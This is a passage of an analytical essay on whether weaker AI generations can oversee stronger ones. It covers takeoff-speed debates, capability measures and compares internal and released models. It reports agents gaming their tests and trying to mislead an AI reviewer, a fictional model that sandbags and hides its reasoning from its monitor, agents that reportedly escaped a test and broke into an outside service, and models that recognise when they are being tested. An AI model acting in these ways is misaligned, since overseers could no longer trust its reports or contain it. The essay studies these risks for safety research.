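The same study includes the most direct test of bootstrapping so far. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by writing training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a set of automated behaviour tests, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training.

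So a weaker model can do much of the routine work of aligning a slightly stronger one. The gap was small, though, at 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 also started with an early Opus that had already learned from some alignment data. The tests covered ten known faults, so a model that had learned to hide a new kind of fault could have scored just as well.

New kinds of failure do appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a very long time. OpenAI found no reason in its existing tests to prevent limited use inside the company, but staff then saw failures that those tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. People caught the problem in time, which is how bootstrapping is meant to work, but they caught it by using the model, and that could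 be too late with a more dangerous one.

Chen and colleagues also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most had rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The researchers note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might manipulate the tests themselves.

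### Smooth progress at high speed

Some people who expect continuous progress still doubt that it would leave enough time for bootstrapping. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, describes a hypothetical later model that is as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher. The chips used to train it could run tens of millions of copies, which would in effect join a research staff of hundreds. The post's guess is that AI could then go from expert level to being able to overthrow humanity in less than a year, with no break in the trend.

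Ten generations in a year would leave about five weeks for each. Sonnet 5's 60 hours of work would fit easily, but the work people have to do might not. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so researchers would need many long trials to study them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* adds that the last stages of such a takeoff would shrink the most, because AI would by then be doing nearly all the research. People would therefore have the least time to check the last models, which could do the most damage.

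*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicts the plan under this kind of pressure. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, uses copies of one model, Agent-3, to monitor the next, Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of progress in AI research every week. Agent-4 thinks in an internal language that Agent-3 can't read, and it can make itself look good to Agent-3. Agent-3 still finds that Agent-4 gets better at alignment research when its overseers add random noise to its workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly on purpose.

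This is a strong hint but not proof, and a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds the disloyal Agent-5. In the other, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4, goes back to a weaker model and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The older generation gives the same warning in both endings, but only in the second are people willing to lose time because of it. A developer that adopts bootstrapping therefore needs to decide in advance how much evidence will make it stop.

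### Short timelines and slow takeoff

If the time between human-level AI and superintelligence is so valuable, it might make sense to reach it early and make it last longer. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case its two authors could find for this view, though neither fully accepts it. Here AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly human-level AI.

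Much of the case is about "overhang", a stock of unused computing power. If developers hold back while chips keep getting better and more plentiful, a later breakthrough could use all of them at once and cause a jump in capability. Building AI sooner uses the computing power as it becomes available. The essay also argues that coordination is easier while only a few companies, all of them Western, are at the frontier, and that a month of safety research on powerful models is worth more than a month spent before they exist. The 2026 experiments support the last claim, since nobody could have run them with the models of 2023. The point about Western companies looks weaker now, given Amodei's estimate that Chinese models trail by as little as six months.

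One commenter on the essay reasons that if a six-month pause now meant losing three months during takeoff, the pause would be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff were worth less than two months before it. Another commenter thinks the later months are worth ten times as much, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile, but nobody has measured either figure.

The most direct reply, from another commenter, is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. On this view, companies can only choose whether to go faster now. Going faster would help if unused chips are the main danger and alignment is only moderately hard. If AI can improve itself quickly even without spare chips, going faster just brings the danger sooner. Carlsmith's further objection is that a company that races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment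 gives people good reason to doubt that it will, and the race itself makes stopping harder.

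## The view that people with weaker AI can match a stronger AI

Bootstrapping requires each AI generation to be close enough in capability to the next to check it. A third group of writers thinks people with weaker AI could match a stronger AI across a much wider capability gap, because a large lead in intelligence may bring only a small lead in power. Power also depends on money, laboratories, legal authority and other people's cooperation, and people start with nearly all of these.

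### Long-term plans in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman say they think a takeover would be unlike a chess match between a person and a computer, because people would use AI too. They concede that an AI may one day far outperform everyone alive in many fields and may be able to pursue a plan over years.

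They distinguish short-term work from long-term work. Short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing software, produces something that people can judge on its own merits. Long-term work, such as running a company or a country, involves strategies whose value becomes clear only after years. They consider a contest between an AI that makes its own long-term plans and people who make theirs with the help of short-term AI. People would lose only if the long-term AI were far more powerful, in several important areas, than people with those tools.

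Barak and Edelman doubt that a stronger AI would have much advantage in long-term planning, because the world is hard to predict. A powerful computer forecasts next week's weather much better than a simple rule does, but neither can predict much about a particular day next year. They expect the same in business and politics, where results depend on large numbers of people reacting to one another. If small errors in a forecast double every day, a forecaster whose initial error is a thousand times smaller can predict only about ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

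Barak and Edelman also imagine two rival firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. They argue that the AI chief executive could gain a decisive advantage only from strategies too intricate to explain, which a board would have to follow blindly for years. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from human leaders is weaker. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who became doctors had an average cognitive score of 7.4, while those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 but earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent. But all these people fall within a narrow human range, so we can't infer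 from these figures how a mind far outside it would perform.

They concede many tasks to AI, including software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery. They are sceptical about manipulation, and point out that being much cleverer than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone.

These concessions matter a great deal for people using last year's AI. A hostile AI may not need a brilliant long-term plan if it can do slightly better at each of many short tasks and adjust as it goes. Barak and Edelman answer that people would have short-term AI too, but this works best if people's AI is about as good as the attacker's. If it is a generation behind, people are at the greatest disadvantage on short tasks, where intelligence helps most.

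Chess gives another reason for caution. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and computers consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero, presumably because the people would no longer add anything. Chess is far more predictable than politics, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it shows that human help can be valuable for years and then lose its value.

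The essay also relied on a claim about training that has held up poorly. Reinforcement learning gives an AI little to learn from if the reward comes only after a long series of steps and any step can ruin the attempt. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, about 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004 per cent survive 1,000. Barak and Edelman therefore expected powerful AI to come from training on short tasks, which would be unlikely to produce long-term goals. Developers now use reinforcement learning routinely, and OpenAI has built a model that can work on one problem for a very long time, though still much less than the years a political strategy takes.

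Training on short tasks might not prevent long-term goals. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum version pointed out that an AI could acquire such a goal by chance during training. It would then have good reason to do well on every short task, because training might change its goal if it did poorly, and so its work would look just like that of a harmless tool.

### Power depends on deployment

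In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human direction. They split intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). An AI might be able to design a drug, for example, but it has no power to treat anyone until a company makes the drug, a regulator approves it and doctors prescribe it. Kapoor also argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices.

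Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes several stages between a new capability and its effects, each of which takes time. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

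A rule that two people must separately approve a large payment doesn't require either of them to be cleverer than the program requesting it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The measures they favour include auditing, fail-safes, automatic cut-offs, giving each system only the access its task requires, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Barak and Edelman likewise hoped that AI tools would help people formally verify far more software.

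Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's abilities to improve along with AI, because people owe most of their abilities to tools, including AI. Better AI should therefore improve both sides of any contest. On this basis, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predicted the same for forecasting political events, especially against teams with simple software. In their view, chance sets a limit to forecasting that good teams have almost reached. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no evolutionary reason for them to be close to the limit.

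Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still don't expect self-improvement alone to produce superintelligence, because the external limits would remain.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan discussed these questions with Ajeya Cotra in April 2025, in an exchange published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He argued that AI must learn many jobs by doing them in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive and data accumulate slowly. Cotra thought companies might avoid most of that delay by training AI on games, code and simulations until it could learn new jobs quickly. She thought they might also use their best systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that outsiders would see little until very late.

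Narayanan named several observations that would count against his view:

- an AI that learns a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory;
- an agent that can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell;
- a general personal assistant that works well enough for people to want to use it;
- signs that attackers gain more than defenders in computer security as AI improves;
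- company records showing that staff let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

He called the last of these "really strong evidence". Cotra would find it reassuring if AI needed vast amounts of data from each job. Harmful abilities would then appear first in weaker forms, and people could practise defending against them with tools built on the previous generation. They therefore agreed about what to measure, and both wanted AI companies to reveal more about how they use their systems internally.

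Narayanan and Cotra disagreed about what people could do with a warning. Narayanan thinks safety measures should assume that every model can escape and copy itself. He would rather let weak models spread, so that defences develop alongside them, than first face the problem with a very strong model. Cotra replied that powerful AIs with bad goals might work together, in which case people could not rely on some of them to restrain the others.

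She also challenged the idea that institutions will stay in charge. Companies may have to follow their AI's advice on everything because their competitors do, which would leave human executives with only nominal control. Narayanan agreed that this will happen, though over decades, and wasn't sure that it would be dangerous. But a defence that depends on people refusing an AI's request is much weaker once companies can't refuse without falling too far behind their competitors.

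Regulation and customers' preferences also slow the adoption of AI for harmful uses much less than for helpful ones. Cotra pointed out that cautious hospitals and law firms can delay the day when AI does every job, but a single reckless or hostile user could cause the first catastrophe.

### A model of intelligence and speed

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much superintelligence would speed up discovery. A simulated agent tests hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and confirming a useful one raises the agent's score and may unlock others that depend on it. Most scenarios also include hypotheses that can never help. The simulation measures how long the agent takes to make every gain it can.

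Intelligence in this model is a number, β, between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and the rest of the time the agent picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is:

β + (1 − β) × r

The "intelligence multiplier" is how many times faster the more intelligent agent works. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are useful, the ordinary agent has a 0.55 chance of picking a useful one and the superintelligent agent has a 0.95 chance, so the multiplier is about 1.7. If only one in twenty is useful, the chances are 0.145 and 0.905, and the multiplier is about 6.2. However rare useful hypotheses become, the multiplier can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9.

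The table gives the average time each agent took. A digital test takes 1 unit of time and a physical test takes 100. The first two scenarios use digital tests and start the agent with 70 per cent of the knowledge, and the others start it with 10 per cent.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no duds | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, many duds | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
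| Digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital tests with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical tests with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

When the remaining tasks are easy, the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary agent, because even the ordinary agent wastes little time. Adding duds raises the ratio to 7.5, mainly because they slow the ordinary agent down and hardly change the superintelligent agent's time.

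Physical tests barely affect the multiplier, but they give people much more time to respond. If a digital test takes a minute, the superintelligent agent finishes in about ten minutes and the ordinary one in about an hour and a half. If a physical test takes a week, the superintelligent agent needs about ten weeks and the ordinary one about twenty months. Luuk's example from drug discovery is slower still, since making a compound takes days or weeks, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Running many experiments at once helps only up to a point, because some depend on the results of others.

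Chokepoints are steps at which the agent must wait for authorisation. Luuk puts them on the ten hypotheses that unlock the most others, and in the digital scenario each takes twenty times as long as an ordinary test. They make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, so Luuk concludes that they constrain superintelligence disproportionately. That is true in percentage terms, but in absolute terms they delay the ordinary agent more, by about 56 units of time against 41, and the superintelligent agent still finishes almost three times sooner. The delay helps defenders only if people use it to notice and stop an attack, and the same waiting periods may slow the defenders' own work.

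The cap of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents. A simulated agent with a β of 0.009 was up to 55 times slower than the superintelligent one. Nobody knows which β would represent people with last year's AI. The model also assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test. Luuk calls this the model's strongest assumption and accepts that better instruments could make later experiments much faster.

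Another important assumption is that greater intelligence only makes discoveries come sooner. Every agent in the simulation ends up with roughly the same score, so a stronger agent never discovers anything that a weaker one would miss. Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans is about the opposite case, in which no amount of extra time would help the weaker side.

Steve Newman's *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, suggests how both could be partly right. Newman observed that computers were astronomically better than people at multiplication, better by a large but much smaller margin at chess, and still worse at writing novels. Perhaps intelligence brings diminishing returns as problems become more open-ended. But skill also compounds within a project. If a plan has twice as many steps as necessary and each step takes twice as long, the work takes four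 times as long. A task slightly beyond one model can therefore be easy for the next, even if the newer model is only modestly better on average. If hiding from defenders were such a task, defenders using the older model would struggle to detect the newer one.

### Where the view holds

The case for this view is strongest when a hostile AI needs something from the physical world. To develop a new weapon, it would have to obtain materials and equipment, run experiments and wait for results, and each step would give people a chance to notice. Luuk compares a superintelligence with Archimedes, who could not have worked out relativity however clever he was, because he lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics and measurements. The comparison is less reassuring if the necessary knowledge already exists, because an AI that can reach a dangerous machine someone else has built may need only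 a password to use it.

Requiring people's consent can also slow an AI down, provided that tricking one person isn't enough. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion important, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that events have already falsified, or will soon falsify, both that prediction and their prediction about forecasting. Even a very persuasive AI would find it much easier to deceive one tired administrator than to get through a system in which several people must separately approve an action and confirm it through another channel.

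The view is weakest in purely digital settings, as Luuk acknowledges. An AI looking for a software flaw can test ideas at the speed of a computer and may be able to use what it finds immediately. Moving money or changing a data centre's settings can take seconds. Luuk therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring someone to turn a physical key before a critical action.

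In 2025, Narayanan told Cotra that computer security was in "a pretty good place" and that he saw no sign in any field of attackers gaining the advantage. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test that one of the world's leading AI companies was running and broke into Hugging Face. They escaped by cooperating, as Cotra had feared. Control may be possible in principle, but the claim that it isn't particularly difficult in practice is now hard to defend. The break-in does support Narayanan's advice to assume that any model can escape. It doesn't show whether attackers now have a general advantage, because that also depends on how much AI has helped defenders.

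People may not hear of all the warnings. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two further incidents, involving the software library RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, as examples of the risk of underreporting. Narayanan expects clear warning signs only if people do enough of the right kinds of measurement. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor still prefer stronger defences to restrictions on what companies may release, but they note that governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

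In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were relatively few real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could surpass people as completely as it does in chess. An Anthropic mathematician has since found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude, which counts against their view. The proof fits Barak and Edelman's argument better, since it is a product that others can check on its own merits. It also doesn't contradict Luuk, who treats mathematics as the exception to the rule that knowledge requires experiments, and it didn't give Claude a laboratory, money or authority.

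AI has done worse at research that is harder to judge. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a team co-led by Kapoor gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The authors rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 produced, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the AI's papers were nowhere near the standard of a top conference. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released. Still, the contrast with the agents that beat human researchers at an automatically scored task suggests that Barak and Edelman were right to separate work that people can easily grade from work they can't.

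No experiment has yet tested this view's central claim, that superior intelligence brings little advantage in plans lasting years. The results of 2026 have not removed the delays from manufacturing, clinical trials and institutional approval. These delays protect people from an AI whose plans depend on those processes, but they don't stop an AI from copying itself, breaking into computers or corrupting its successor's training.

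## How large the gaps between recent generations are

Bootstrapping works only if each generation is a modest improvement on the last, and Yudkowsky expects a larger jump at some point. The main evidence so far is the record of recent models, which shows small steps or jumps depending on how researchers measure capability. They mainly use three measures: log-perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts text; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests; and the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete.

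### Log-perplexity

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 2.3 if it was one tenth. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average loss per token over a long text outside the training data. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

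*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, includes Pachocki's log-perplexity figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully step by step. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, which began to settle them one after another. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

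Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. They analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

How much a given fall in loss matters depends on the floor, which is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. There is a floor because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. A fall from 0.82 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.27 to 2.14, or by about 6 per cent. If the floor were 0.60, a figure invented for illustration, the error that better models could still remove would drop from 0.22 to 0.16, or by 27 per cent. With a floor of 0.40, that error would drop by 14 per cent.

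Nobody knows the true minimum for log-perplexity. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach it, but expects each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, log-perplexity could fall by less with each generation even as the capability gaps between generations grow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests wear out quickly, because models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of those who take them at the same time. Researchers can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test. The basic relation is:

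expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, another invented figure, models 10, 30 and 40 points above the difficulty should score 73, 95 and 98 per cent respectively. A 10-point increase in ability therefore adds 23 percentage points to the score of a model that starts at the test's difficulty, but only 3 to the score of one that starts 30 points above it. This makes easy tests a poor measure of the gap between two strong models, so the index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

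Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-3.5 at 119, GPT-4 at 126 and Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at the end of 2025, at 154. Epoch AI has compared an average year of frontier progress to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is about 13 points.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, partly from internal tests. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's data, gives 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the form customers get.

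The index is too imprecise to separate some neighbouring releases. GPT-5.1 scored 150.3 (error range 148.8 to 152.0) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (error range 149.0 to 157.0), so the true difference could be close to nothing or several points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new method for calculating the index that gives better-founded error ranges and lets researchers compare two models directly.

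### The time horizon

METR measures AI progress in a more familiar unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original set ran from single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts had eight hours to make progress.

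*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The Chinese site 53AI gives METR's figure for the next big step, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

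That limit makes the latest gaps very uncertain. METR's error range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. On the central estimate, the horizon doubled twice in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, but given the range for Opus 4.6, it could have doubled less than once or more than four times. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

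Even a precise horizon would apply to only one kind of work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real workplace tasks often require people to deal with one another and work out what needs doing. Overseeing a new model is much more like those workplace tasks, so a model with twice its predecessor's horizon isn't necessarily twice as hard to oversee.

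### The same models on different rulers

The table compares OpenAI's models in order of release. The ECI scores are Epoch AI's, except the last, which comes from Anthropic's version.

| Model | Log-perplexity | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 119 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
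| o3 | 0.902 | 147 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176 | – |

Log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, while ECI rose 21 points. Of those points, 14 came in the step from GPT-4o to o1, when reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its log-perplexity.

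One of Zvi's main objections to log-perplexity as a measure is that it barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time must have come from later stages of training. He still thinks the measure is useful, and that the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 marks a huge advance.

Part of the flat stretch may come from a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and its figures may not correct for the switch. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 225. If the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 225 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a switch would make newer models look worse and could hide real progress.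 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead. Microsoft could compare its models with OpenAI's directly because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The steep part of the curve is also disputed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it had little test data. Microsoft's result doesn't resolve the dispute because it is based on the same data.

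The other measures give some support to caution. ECI has not sped up in 2026 by anything like a factor of seven. Its clearest acceleration came in April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that its pace rose by about 90 per cent. Epoch AI also estimates that METR's time horizon began growing about 40 per cent faster that October. METR has since proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity results and the capability measures that doesn't require an error in OpenAI's data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If a model with a much better base made poorer use of long reasoning, it could gain less on ECI than its log-perplexity would suggest. METR published the idea in a research note that had less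 review than its usual reports.

The industry-wide trend also hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. A forecast of the next Claude model based on the industry average would therefore have been too low while Anthropic was catching up.

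### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether gradual improvement in AI would bring gradual changes in what it can do. OpenAI's mathematics results are the best recent evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at the levels of log-perplexity where they did. Zvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

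Long chains of reasoning can produce this pattern without any jump in the underlying skill. If a proof has 300 steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step wrong 2 per cent of the time will complete about one attempt in 430. If its error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, it will complete more than one in five. Completed proofs would go from rare to common, even though accuracy on single steps rose only from 98 to 99.5 per cent.

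A developer that measured single steps could in principle have predicted the proofs, if it also knew how many steps they required and whether the model could correct its own mistakes. It couldn't predict an ability nobody has thought of, because it wouldn't know what to measure. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 has this problem in practice. He can extrapolate the number fairly well, but he writes that OpenAI may not be testing today for the abilities that will come with it.

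OpenAI noticed the change when it moved from one model to another, so some of the suddenness may be due to the size of that step. If staff had tested several models in between, they might have seen a few easy problems solved first. This should somewhat reassure supporters of bootstrapping, since it suggests that developers could make transitions more gradual by testing more intermediate versions. It would help outsiders less, because they see only the models that companies choose to release.

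### Anthropic's figures and its criticism of log-perplexity

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 reached 0.237 in November. Each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so readers can compare the shape of this curve with OpenAI's but not the height, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's far better-looking numbers are therefore not evidence that its models are better than OpenAI's.

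Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main criticism is that it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, yet they scored about 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of ECI. No fixed ratio between loss and ability could fit OpenAI's models, which gained 22 points on the same version from GPT-4o to o3 while their loss fell by 0.002, and another 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while it fell by 0.141.

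Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This is a problem for defenders, because a model with an unremarkable loss could still be much stronger than the model they use to check it.

He also thinks developers could easily distort the number if anything important depended on it, as it would under Pachocki's proposal for common limits. A company could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and report a worse loss without weakening the finished product. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a worse ECI score, it would have to damage its product or lie about the results.

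But loss may indicate how hard a model is to oversee in ways that ECI doesn't. People and older models often monitor a new model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Two models with equal ECI scores could therefore be very different to supervise, if one writes out reasoning that the other doesn't need to. Kaplan accepts that this is a problem, but he expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

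Kaplan also gives what he calls preliminary evidence that a stronger base can make a model safer. Anthropic put four recent models through similar later training, then ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly for that reason.

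### Internal and released models

Kaplan's charts also include three models that Anthropic has not released, the last of which is the strongest it uses internally. These models' scores are the first detailed measurements of the gap between what a leading company has and what everybody else can use. The table compares each model with the strongest charted Claude model that Anthropic released in the same month, using scores from Anthropic's version of ECI.

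| Month in 2026 | Released model | Internal model | ECI gap | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 | 0.010 |
| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 | 0.012 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 | 0.012 |

The gap grew almost sixfold in three months on ECI but hardly changed on loss. Three data points are too few to establish a trend, and the gap in any month depends on what Anthropic happened to release. Still, the November gap is larger than the 4.8 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so outsiders were more than a full release behind on the day the newest model came out.

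LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) estimates from a METR chart that Anthropic has recently been progressing at about 29 points a year. At that pace, 6.9 points is nearly three months of progress. METR finds that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, so the same 6.9 points would have taken about six months at the earlier pace. OpenAI's gap looks similar. Its internal model from November has a log-perplexity of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference of a little over two months at the recent rate of decline. Another two and a half months at that rate would bring OpenAI to 0.70, the upper edge of Pachocki's window.

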